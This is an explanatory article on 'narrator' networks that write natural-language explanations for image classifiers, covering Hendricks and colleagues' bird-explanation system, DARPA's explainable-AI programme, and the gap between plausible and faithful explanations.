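# The Hamlet strategy: pairing a vision network with a language network that explains its decisions

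## What the Hamlet strategy is

The Hamlet strategy is an informal name for pairing a neural network with a second one that explains the first one's decisions in ordinary language. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, and it often works well even though the people who built it can't tell how it reaches its decisions. The name alludes to Shakespeare's prince, whose soliloquies reveal his thoughts to the audience. The name has no known author, and researchers who build these systems generally speak of textual or visual explanations instead.

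The target network is the network whose decisions need explaining, and the narrator is the network that produces sentences about those decisions.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) gives an early example, in which the system names birds. The target network labels a photograph "Western Grebe", and the narrator adds that the bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The example was chosen because of the red eye. An ordinary captioning program might describe the same picture as a large bird with a white neck and a black back, in the water, which is accurate but would also fit a Laysan albatross. The red eye distinguishes the two species, so mentioning it gives the reader a reason for choosing this label over the other, and anyone can check that reason against the photograph.

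### What the classifier computes

The target network here is an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and puts out one label from a fixed list. A colour photograph reaches it as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel. These pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of many small units called neurons or nodes. A unit takes many numbers in and puts one number out. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in the commonest design replaces a negative total with zero:

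$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are outputs of the layer below, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is the constant, and $a$ is the unit's activation. The last layer outputs one score for each possible label. For the birds, that means 200 scores, one per species, and the software prints the name of the species with the highest score.

The network computes new activations for every photograph. Its weights hold what it has learned and change only during training, when a program feeds in labelled pictures, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, compared the result to a box with millions of knobs, according to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*. After training, the bird classifier named the right species 84% of the time, without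 anyone having to write rules about eyes or beaks.

Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and activation in it, but reading them explains little. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, has over 60 million weights. In Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), the computer scientist Jason Yosinski said that understanding the network would require some understanding of all those numbers. A single weight also means almost nothing on its own. It sets how heavily one unit counts another's output, and whether that matters for a given photograph depends on what thousands of other units are doing at the same time.

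Looking at units instead of weights helps somewhat. Yosinski found a unit that responded to faces, which could be the start of an explanation. But he also searched for the images that activated AlexNet's units most strongly, without requiring them to resemble real pictures. In many cases, most of the results looked like static to people. A unit that responds to faces may also respond to other things, so the label "face" may be convenient for the researcher but describe the unit poorly.

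### How the narrator writes a sentence

The narrator is a language network, and it builds its sentence one word at a time. At each step its input is the words so far, together with information about the picture. Its output is a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the sentence and runs the network again, until the network produces a marker that means "stop". The probability of a whole sentence is therefore a product of many small choices:

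$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\, I,\, C)$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, $I$ stands for the information about the image and $C$ for the label.

Suppose the sentence so far is "this bird has a long white". The narrator might give "neck" a high probability, "tail" a lower one, and "Tuesday" almost none. These probabilities depend partly on the picture and partly on which words tend to follow others in the human-written bird descriptions the narrator trained on. A finished sentence does not show which of these two sources a given word came from.

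In the grebe case, the narrator has some access to the inside of the target network. Its image input is 8,192 activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and it also receives the predicted label. But it generates only the description. In Hendricks and colleagues' examples, the system prints the label, then the word "because", then the narrator's description. The word "because", which presents the description as a reason for the decision, comes from a template rather than from either network.

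### The hope

The Hamlet strategy is attractive because a reader with no training in machine learning could check the reasons given for a decision. Nautilus recounts a hospital case that shows how much this can matter. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the low-risk ones could go home. Of the several methods the team tried, neural networks were right most often, but another method produced rules that people could read, including one to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma.

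The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. The hospital had a policy of putting pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, and the policy worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the episode, were confident that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen it there. The error came to light in one of the other models because its reasoning was in a form that a doctor could dispute.

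People who use predictions will sometimes give up accuracy to get an explanation. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a choice between an accurate neural network that he could not explain and a less accurate set of rules that he could. The company chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. The Hamlet strategy is meant to make that choice unnecessary by keeping the accurate network and using a second network, the narrator, to give readable reasons.

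### DARPA's programme

The grebe system appeared just as the US military began to spend heavily on research into explanation. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, formulated a programme on explainable AI in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The agency explained its thinking in its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Early AI programs had reasoned by explicit logical steps, and a record of those steps could serve as the basis of an explanation, but the programs were expensive and brittle. Machine learning worked better but left no comparable record.

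The programme was meant to help people who have to act on a machine's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pass on a tip. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed questions such a person would want to ask, beginning with "Why did you do that?" and later including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The first question is about a single decision, but the other two require some understanding of how the system will behave next time, which a sentence about one photograph may not give.

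DARPA sketched three routes. The first was to build models with a more readable structure from the start. The second, which it called model induction, was to treat the network as a black box, vary its inputs and infer a simpler model from its outputs. The Hamlet strategy falls under the third, deep explanation, which meant altering or extending neural networks themselves. DARPA cited the bird paper and suggested that researchers might extend image-captioning methods to train "a second deep network to generate explanations". They could do this without first working out what the original network's internal features stood for.

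That last provision makes the strategy practical, since working out what the features stand for is the hard part. It is also a reason for concern, because if nobody has established what the activations mean, it is unclear what would make the narrator's words a translation of them. Under model induction, the same document also raises the possibility of using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, and in everyday English that word means supplying a respectable reason after the fact.

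Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, counted eleven teams developing systems in 2019 and a twelfth working on the psychology of explanation. They planned to judge the explanations mainly by whether users found them satisfactory, could predict what the system would do, performed their tasks better, and trusted the system when they should.

### Fern's explanation net

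One of the eleven teams worked at Oregon State University under Alan Fern, a computer scientist. The university announced the grant in 2017 as $6.5 million over four years, and quoted Fern's ambition of "translating these deep network decisions into sentences and visualizations". Fern wanted to look inside the networks and was dismissive of explanations based on behaviour alone. In an interview for the university's *AI, explain yourself*, he compared that approach to guessing at another person's motives, which might produce a good guess, but "it's still just a guess".

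Fern told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace the firing of every node in the network, but that such a trace would be "completely uninterpretable to a human". As a compromise, his team proposed a second network, which he called an "explanation net", that would learn which activity in the first one mattered most for a particular decision.

His Oregon State colleagues worked out a version in Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. Their module attaches to one layer of the target network. As *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it, the module squeezes that layer's thousands of activations down to a handful of numbers, the x-features, and then tries to recover the target network's score for a given label from a weighted sum of them:

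$$\hat{y} = v_1x_1 + v_2x_2 + \dots + v_kx_k \approx y$$

Here $y$ is the score that the target network gave, $\hat{y}$ is the imitation, the $x$'s are now the x-features, and $k$ is small. Training also pushes the module to reconstruct part of the original layer and to keep the x-features from duplicating one another. If the imitation is close, the x-features contain enough information to reproduce the score, and a person can study a handful of numbers instead of thousands.

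But x-features are still numbers. Qi and colleagues displayed them as pictures so that a person could try to see what each one responded to. Gunning and Aha note that x-features "are not initially human interpretable" and that the Oregon State system relied on human experts to describe them. If an expert attaches the wrong description, the explanation will be wrong even if the imitation is good. The team ended up working mostly on visual explanations, and Oregon State University said that mapping a system's internal concepts to spoken language was daunting.

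The explanation net is related to the narrator but doesn't produce language. It has to reproduce the target network's score, which connects it firmly to the decision. The bird narrator does produce language, but no comparable requirement ties its words to the score. Much of the difficulty of the Hamlet strategy lies in building one system that explains a decision in words and is also firmly connected to that decision.

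### Who is speaking?

The theatrical image is a good one up to a point. In the third act Hamlet comes upon his uncle Claudius at prayer, draws his sword, and leaves without using it. Anyone who saw only that would be free to suppose mercy or cowardice. The soliloquy supplies a different reason: a man killed while praying would go to heaven, and Hamlet wants him in hell. (Critics since the Romantics have suspected that even this is an excuse for delay, so a soliloquy is not proof either.)

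The comparison to Hamlet is misleading because Hamlet explains his own reasons. The grebe classifier only produces a label, and a separate network with its own training and weights writes the sentence about the red eye. That network is more like Horatio, the friend whom the dying Hamlet asks to tell his story. Horatio can tell it because Hamlet confided in him. It is far from clear whether the classifier's activations give the language network comparable information about how the classifier reached its label.

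An experiment described in Nautilus shows how the strategy could go wrong. Abhishek Das, Dhruv Batra and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about pictures by examining one small patch at a time, which let them follow where it looked. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network started at the bottom of the picture instead of searching for a window, and stopped if it found a bed, presumably because the windows with drapes in its training pictures tended to be in bedrooms. If a language network trained on people's descriptions of rooms had to explain that answer, it might well mention fabric hanging on either side of the glass. This could be true of the photograph, and most readers would accept it as a reason for the answer, but it would be the wrong explanation because the vision network had relied on the bed.

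The worry has outlasted DARPA's programme. In March 2026 MIT News described models that select named concepts, such as yellow legs and blue wings, before they identify a barn swallow. One of the researchers warned that even these models may use information that nobody has named. The doubt is greater when a separate language network writes the explanation, because its sentence about the grebe's red eye would read the same whether or not the eye had affected the classifier's score. Readers therefore can't tell from the sentence whether the language network is reporting the classifier's reasons or composing reasons that suit the label.

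## A narrator for a bird classifier, step by step

The narrator that mentioned the grebe's red eye learned to write from sentences that people had written about photographs of birds. The photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds, a standard test set with 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, added the sentences. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected ten sentences for every picture. (Hendricks and colleagues, who reused the sentences, give the number as five.)

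The workers had to describe the bird's appearance in at least ten words, with a diagram of bird anatomy to help them. They were also told not to name the species, even if they knew it, and not to describe the background or the bird's behaviour. Reed and colleagues wanted the sentences for a different task, recognising unfamiliar species from descriptions, so the workers were not trying to explain a classification. Some of their sentences still single out a species, but others, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, would fit several.

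This makes the method easy to reuse. *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a guide from the explainable-AI toolkit XAITK, suggests applying it to any set of very similar categories whose pictures come with descriptions, and notes that the descriptions don't have to be explanations.

### What the narrator receives

The narrator consists of two stacked LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before, which here is a list of 1,000 numbers. The lower LSTM takes in the previous word. The upper LSTM takes in the lower one's output, along with the 8,192 activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer and a list of numbers representing the species. It then outputs a probability for each possible next word.

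The numbers standing for the species label also summarize how people describe that kind of bird. To make them, Hendricks and colleagues first trained a separate LSTM to write sentences about the pictures, then averaged its internal state over the sentences for each species. The team wanted the label to correct the narrator when the activations are ambiguous. If they leave it unclear whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow, the label can tip the narrator towards whichever is more likely for the species. But it can also lead the narrator to mention a red eye that isn't in the picture.

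Hendricks and colleagues took a classifier that had already learned the birds, extracted its activations, and adjusted only the narrator's weights. Training the narrator therefore didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it also didn't push the classifier to become easier to describe. Press coverage got the order of training wrong. Low (2018), in *For Artificial Intelligence To Thrive, It Must Explain Itself*, reposted an article from The Economist in which one system learns to classify birds while the other "learns simultaneously to classify the behaviour of the first system". The abstract of Hendricks and colleagues' paper may have encouraged this error, since it describes a model that "jointly predicts a class label, and explains" it.

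The Economist also described the narrator as matching sentences to the pattern of connections between the classifier's neurons. Those connections are the weights, but the narrator receives only activations.

### Imitating human sentences

Training minimises a total with two parts. The first, which the paper calls the relevance loss, measures how badly the narrator predicts what a person wrote:

$$L_R = -\log p(w_1,\dots,w_T)$$

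Here $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words of the human sentence, and $p$ is the probability that the narrator gives to the whole sentence, given the image $I$ and the species $C$. Since that probability is a product with one factor per word, its logarithm is a sum, and every word adds its own share to the loss. The program averages the result over a batch of examples. (The paper prints its version of the formula without the minus sign, evidently a slip, since training has to make the quantity small.)

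Suppose a worker wrote "a bird with a red eye", and the program has fed the narrator the words up to the second "a". If the narrator gives "red" a probability of 0.5, the word adds about 0.7 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The program then adjusts the narrator's weights slightly to make "red" more probable in that position, for that picture and that species. Over many thousands of sentences, the narrator learns to write the way the workers did.

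That includes writing blandly where the workers did. The loss scores each word separately and doesn't give extra weight to words that set one species apart. A list of good words wouldn't fix this, because identifying a bird often takes a combination of features. Hendricks and colleagues give the example of an all-black bird with a bright red eye. Plenty of birds are black and others have red eyes, but the two together suggest a bronzed cowbird.

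### A reward for sentences that identify the species

The second part of the objective deals with the whole sentence at once. Hendricks and colleagues trained another network, a text classifier, to guess the species from a human-written sentence without the picture. It was right on 22% of new sentences. That is poor, but guessing among 200 species would succeed only 0.5% of the time, and the classifier did well when the sentence was informative. In the conference version of the paper, Hendricks and colleagues report that it gave red-winged blackbird a score of 0.99 for a worker's sentence about a mostly black bird with a small red and yellow portion in its wing.

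During the narrator's training, the program has the narrator write a sentence $\tilde{w}$, passes it to the text classifier, and uses the probability of the correct species as a reward:

$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

The full objective subtracts the average reward, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets its importance, from the imitation loss:

$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

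The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the sentences the narrator might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one.

Ordinary training doesn't work for this second part. It calculates how the loss would change if a weight changed very slightly, which requires the loss to change smoothly. The loss doesn't change smoothly when the sentence is sampled, because a tiny change in a weight makes "red" slightly more probable, but the word the program draws either stays the same or switches to a different one. Computing the average exactly would avoid the problem, but there are far too many possible sentences to do that.

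Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 for learning from rewards. It rests on a short piece of calculus. Write the average reward as a sum over sentences and take its slope with respect to the narrator's weights $W$. The text classifier stays fixed, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla_W \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w})\,R_D(\tilde{w}) = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W\, p(\tilde{w}) = \sum_{\tilde{w}} p(\tilde{w})\,R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})$$

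The last step uses the fact that the slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$. The right-hand side is again an average over the narrator's sentences, so the program can estimate it by drawing a sentence and looking up its reward. It then adjusts the weights to make that sentence more probable, in proportion to the reward. The program can calculate the slope because a given sentence's probability changes smoothly with the weights, even though drawing a sentence is not a smooth operation.

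An invented example shows the effect. The photograph shows a Western Grebe, and the narrator can write only two sentences:

- "This is a white bird with black wings" fits many species, so the text classifier gives the grebe a probability of 0.02.
- "This bird has a long white neck and a red eye" fits few, and the text classifier gives the grebe 0.60.

At first the narrator writes the generic sentence 70% of the time and the specific one 30%. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.194. A single weight controls the balance through the usual S-shaped curve, and raising it favours the specific sentence. The slope of $\log p$ is then 0.7 for the specific sentence and −0.3 for the generic one. If the program draws the generic sentence, it moves the weight in proportion to 0.02 × (−0.3), or −0.006, a tiny step towards the generic sentence. If it draws the specific one, the step is 0.60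 × 0.7, or 0.42, in the other direction. The average step is about 0.12 towards the specific sentence. Once the narrator writes that sentence 60% of the time, the average reward rises to 0.368.

Now suppose the grebe in the photograph has its head turned away, so no eye is visible. The rewards are the same, because the text classifier never receives the photograph. Only the imitation loss discourages mentioning a red eye, and only weakly if the workers mentioned red eyes in most of their other sentences about grebes.

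### How well it worked

To find out what the photograph, the label and the reward each contributed, Hendricks and colleagues trained versions of the narrator that lacked some of them. They then compared the resulting sentences with ones people had written.

METEOR and CIDEr are standard scores for comparing a generated sentence with human ones. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms, while CIDEr counts shared short runs of words and gives more weight to unusual ones. Class similarity is CIDEr measured against all the human sentences for the species instead of those for one photograph. Class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 are ranked by how similar their human sentences are to the generated one, so lower is better. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences for 91 photographs from 1 (best explanation) to 5.

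| What the narrator had | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Experts' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Label | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and label | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Label and reward | 28.6 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 15.5 | no ranking |
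| Photograph, label and reward | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The complete narrator has the best score in every column. The reward accounts for most of the improvement, raising CIDEr by 12 points when the narrator already has the photograph and the label. It also makes the sentences far easier to trace to a species. The text classifier recovers the right species from 59% of the complete narrator's sentences, against 22% for the version that has only the photograph. Hendricks and colleagues report these figures but call the measure unfair, since they had trained some of the versions to raise it. Even so, the text classifier does strikingly better on the narrator's sentences than on those that people wrote. The narrator may have learned which features set species apart, or just which phrases this particular text classifier responds to. Class rank, which doesn't depend on the text classifier,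 improved too, so the gain probably doesn't come entirely from learning those phrases.

The version with label and reward never receives a photograph, so it writes the same sentence for every picture of a species. It still scores 51.7 on CIDEr, which the team treats as a measure of relevance to the image, and beats the version with photograph and label but no reward. Adding the photograph raises its score by 5 points. Birds of one species mostly look alike, so a good description of the species will usually suit the individual. Most of a high score can therefore come from the species label and what people tend to write about that species.

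The photograph makes some difference. The version given only the label describes every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head. For the two woodpecker pictures that Hendricks and colleagues print, the complete narrator mentions the red spot for the bird that has one and leaves it out for the bird that doesn't.

The expert bird watchers' rankings are weak evidence. Random ranking would give every version an average of 3, and all five fall between 2.78 and 3.22. The complete narrator beats the label-only version by 0.14 of a place, and the version with photograph and reward, which came second on CIDEr, came last in these rankings. In another test, five Mechanical Turk workers read a sentence and chose which of two photographs it described. At least four of the five picked the right photograph for 56% of the complete narrator's sentences and 52% of the photograph-only version's. Guessing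 would give about 19%, so both kinds of sentence helped, but the difference between them is only eight photographs out of 200.

The automatic scores cover only photographs the classifier labelled correctly, although the team reports the same trends across all photographs. But a reader probably wants an explanation most when the label is wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the narrator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. Hendricks and colleagues note that such sentences often mention features the picture shares with the wrongly predicted species. That could help a user see how the mistake was possible, but it could also make the mistake more convincing.

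### Features that are not in the picture

Hendricks and colleagues also changed the label by hand while keeping the photograph the same. For a picture of a cliff swallow with the correct label, the narrator generated a description with a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. When they changed the label to "painted bunting", a species with vivid plumage, the description had a red belly and a blue head. The activations were identical both times, so the new colours came from the label.

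The same thing can happen even when no one has tampered with the label, if the species usually has a feature that the individual bird lacks. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) warned that a narrator may learn to mention a species' usual features "without even looking at the image", and that users would lose trust in it. They had people compare the 2016 narrator's sentences with 2,000 photographs, and in nearly half the cases at least one phrase didn't match the picture.

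To fix this, Hendricks and colleagues add a checking stage called a phrase-critic. For each photograph, the 2016 narrator generates 100 candidate sentences. A program based on grammar rules cuts each sentence into phrases that join a body part to a description, such as "red beak" or "black face". A grounding model, a network that finds the part of a picture a phrase refers to, then compares each phrase with candidate regions of the photograph and returns the best-matching rectangle and a score for the match. They used an existing grounding model, which had been trained on Visual Genome, a large general collection of labelled pictures, without any labels from the bird task.

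Its scores are hard to compare with one another. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic is a further network that corrects for this. It takes in all the phrases of a sentence with their regions and scores, and puts out a single number $S$ for how well the sentence suits the photograph. It learns from pairs of sentences, one right and one wrong, by minimising

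$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{wrong}} - S_{\text{right}} + 1)$$

If the right sentence scores 2.0 and the wrong one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero once the right sentence scores at least one point higher than the wrong one.

Sentences borrowed from other photographs often made poor wrong sentences, because they were so far off that the critic learned little from them or because they happened to fit the new photograph. So the team made ten wrong sentences for each photograph by changing a colour, a size or a body part in a correct one, turning "red head" into "black head" or "yellow belly" into "yellow beak".

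The program discards every candidate sentence whose log-probability under the narrator is below −5, then chooses the remaining one with the highest critic score as the final sentence. Without that threshold, the critic would favour clumsy sentences that mention the same long neck twice, since repeating a correct phrase introduces no error.

For a photograph of a red-faced cormorant, the 2016 narrator's most probable sentence mentioned a red cheek patch and a long white beak. Hendricks and colleagues report that the critic scored this sentence −11.85 and its replacement, which mentioned the red cheek patch and a long neck, −10.22. Across the 2,000 photographs, using the critic raised the share of sentences with every phrase correct from 52% to 62% (the figures in the paper's table; its text gives 51% and 60%). Choosing sentences by the grounding model's average score, without the critic, did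 slightly worse than not checking at all.

The share of correct phrases rose only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.0%. The team suggests that the critic helps more with whole sentences because it was trained to tell sentences apart. The critic would also produce a similar pattern if it chose sentences with fewer phrases, which have fewer chances of error. More than a third of the chosen sentences still contained an error. In one photograph, a bird with a black beak held a red fruit, and the critic accepted the phrase "red beak".

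The critic also did well on a test that wasn't limited to birds, in which some image captions had one wrong word. It distinguished correct captions from incorrect ones 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier system. So it seems fairly good at checking whether sentences match pictures in general.

The grounding model produces rectangles as a by-product, which readers can view next to the sentence. Mechanical Turk workers found the explanation more informative with rectangles in 42% of cases and equally informative in 49%. But the rectangles are easy to misread. A rectangle around the eye shows where the grounding model located the phrase "red eye". The bird classifier wasn't involved in drawing it and may have relied on a different region.

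The same caution applies to another feature of the 2018 system, which explains why a bird is *not* some other species. One of its explanations is that a cardinal is not a scarlet tanager because it doesn't have black wings. The program generates this by taking the most similar-looking picture of a tanager, collecting the phrases that describe it, picking the phrase with the lowest critic score on the cardinal's photograph, and negating it. This procedure never runs the classifier on a picture of the cardinal with black wings, so it doesn't show whether the classifier would then choose "scarlet tanager", though a reader might conclude that it would.

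### Does any of this reward naming what the classifier used?

Hendricks and colleagues wanted their narrator to write sentences that show how the visible evidence fits the label. They didn't claim that it reports how the classifier works. But the word "because" suggests that it does, and whether training supports that reading depends on what each part of the training rewards.

The imitation loss rewards the narrator for writing what a worker would have written. The workers knew nothing about the classifier and were told not to describe the background. If the classifier recognised grebes partly by the water around them, the word "water" would rarely appear in the workers' sentences, and training would teach the narrator to leave it out.

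The narrator receives the classifier's activations, which contain the information available to the classifier's last layer. That layer multiplies the activations by weights to get its scores, but the narrator doesn't have those weights. If the activations reveal the colour of the eye, the narrator can mention it whether the last layer gives that information a large weight or none. *InterpNET (2017)*, which describes another narrator for the same birds, assumes that a network's activations represent its reasoning, but they don't show how the last layer weights the information they contain.

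The reward depends on the sentence, the correct species and a text classifier trained on human sentences, but not on the image classifier. If two image classifiers gave the same labels, one relying on eyes and the other on water, the sentence about the red eye in the invented example above would earn 0.60 with either. The correct species comes from the dataset, and the image classifier's prediction replaces it only after training, so the narrator doesn't receive any of the classifier's decisions while it learns to explain them.

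To tell 200 species apart with 84% accuracy, a classifier needs features that differ between species, and the reward favours naming such features. The features that the classifier uses and the ones that the narrator mentions therefore probably overlap a good deal, and the red eye may well be among them. But if they didn't overlap for some species, neither part of the objective would penalise the mismatch. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues more generally that text generators that learn from human explanations mainly achieve plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, with "no faithfulness guarantee". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the decision. In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) tried to make explanations more faithful by building the sentences from the features responsible for the decision.

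The phrase-critic compares the sentence with the photograph, which makes the sentence more accurate about the bird but can make it less accurate about the classifier. If the classifier mistook the red fruit for a red beak and picked the species on that basis, a narrator that wrote "red beak" would report the decision correctly, but a perfect critic would reject the sentence because the bird has no red beak. The fluency threshold has a similar effect. If the classifier had an unusual reason, such as the water, reporting it would take an unusual sentence, and the program discards improbable sentences before the critic's scores count.

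## Justifying a decision and reporting its cause

Someone who asks why a classifier chose "Western Grebe" may want to know what in the photograph supports that label, or what made the classifier choose it. Hendricks and colleagues called an answer to the first question a justification, and gave the example that the bird is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. They called an answer to the second an introspective explanation, and gave the example that "filter 2 has a high activation". They thought justifications might be more useful to people who don't know much about computer vision.

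Introspective explanations can be less technical than the filter example. Anyone can understand "the classifier chose this label because of the water", which is introspective because its truth depends on the classifier. If someone replaced the water in the photograph with sand and the score for "Western Grebe" stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong. The justification about red eyes is correct as long as the bird has red eyes and red eyes are a sign of a Western Grebe, even if the classifier ignores eyes completely.

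In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish how convincing an explanation is (its plausibility) from how accurately it represents the model's reasoning (its faithfulness). They complain that most researchers don't state which one they are measuring, and that some conflate the two. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasons would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They add that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations for a system to learn from.

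A justification makes no claim about what caused the decision, so it would be odd to criticize it as unfaithful. It becomes misleading when a reader takes it for an introspective explanation, which the word "because" makes more likely.

### The bed and the drapes

Whether a sentence is true of the picture is a separate matter from both plausibility and faithfulness. A good test case is the network that, according to Nautilus, answered a question about drapes by looking for a bed. Suppose it answers "yes, there are drapes" whenever it finds one. Here are some invented cases in which it gives that answer and a narrator supplies a reason:

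| Photograph | Narrator's reason | True of the picture? | Convincing? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with drapes | "Fabric hangs beside the window" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bedroom with drapes | "There is a bed" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bedroom with a bare window | "Fabric hangs beside the window" | No | Only to someone who can't see the picture | No |
| Living room with a sofa that the network mistakes for a bed | "There is a bed" | No | No | Yes |

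For the living room, the faithful explanation has to repeat the network's mistake. A program that compares sentences with photographs, as the phrase-critic for the bird narrator does, would therefore reject it, and it would accept the unfaithful sentence about fabric in the first bedroom.

The real case is less certain than the table. Nautilus inferred the network's method from where it looked, and the paper behind the article mostly reports averages. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave online workers a blurred photograph along with a question and its answer. The workers sharpened the parts someone would need to see to answer the question. The team ranked the regions of each picture by how much the workers had sharpened them, and compared this ranking with one based on how much weight a network gave each region. The correlation was 0.26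 for the best network, compared with 0.62 between one person and another. Part of the 0.26 came from a shared preference for the middle of the picture. When the team left out the workers' maps that favoured the middle, the correlation fell to 0.11.

This is a problem for a narrator that learns from people's sentences, since people probably write about the parts they look at. But a network can give a region a lot of weight without that region changing the answer. To show that the bed mattered, someone would have to remove it from the picture, leave the drapes and ask the question again, and Nautilus reports no such test. (The networks in the paper scored 59% to 62% and people who saw the original pictures scored 80%, although Nautilus wrote that the network answered about as accurately as the best humans.) The bed is still a likely explanation, given the bedrooms in the training pictures.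 Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that machines pick up on "facts about the dataset" and not facts about the world.

### Two classifiers, one sentence

A more general argument doesn't depend on the details of any one network:

1. A narrator that receives only the photograph and the label writes the same sentence for any two classifiers that give that photograph the same label.
2. Two classifiers can give a photograph the same label while relying on different features, such as the bird's eyes and the water behind it.
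3. A sentence that names one feature as the reason can't be a faithful account of both decisions.
4. The sentence is therefore unfaithful to at least one of the two classifiers.

The opening step follows from how the narrator works. Its sentence is some function $N(I, C)$ of the image and the label. If classifiers $f$ and $g$ agree on the image, then $f(I) = g(I)$, and so $N(I, f(I)) = N(I, g(I))$. (If the narrator picks its words at random, two runs may differ, but the probabilities are the same.)

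That classifiers can agree for different reasons is a claim about the world, and a toy example shows how it comes about. Suppose every grebe in the training pictures has a visible red eye and water behind it, and no other bird has either. Let $e$ be 1 if there is a red eye and 0 if not, let $w$ do the same for water, and let the classifier compute a score for "grebe":

$$s = a\,e + b\,w$$

Training should make the score 1 for grebes and 0 for other birds. The other birds score 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, and grebes score 1 whenever $a + b = 1$. This is one equation with two unknowns. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives a classifier that uses only eyes, and $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives one that uses only water. Both score every training picture correctly, so it would take a different kind of picture, such as a grebe on land, to tell them apart.

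D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use a similar comparison with systems of equations. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind. They trained systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the training program's random choices. The copies scored about the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe what a system relies on.

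The differences between copies matter here. Sometimes a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about) is the best clue available. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In such a case, one would expect every copy to learn the same shortcut, so a single sentence could describe them all. But D'Amour and colleagues report that changing the random seed alone can produce predictors with different shortcuts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to produce such differences on purpose, by training a set of models that perform alike on familiar data but differently elsewhere. The more such models can be trained, the less the data determine how a model does the task.

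Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a real pair of this kind. Both classifiers were good at recognising horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other an older type based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small patches of an image. The team divided each classifier's score among the pixels of the picture. The most important pixels for the neural network were on the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher-vector classifier were in the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

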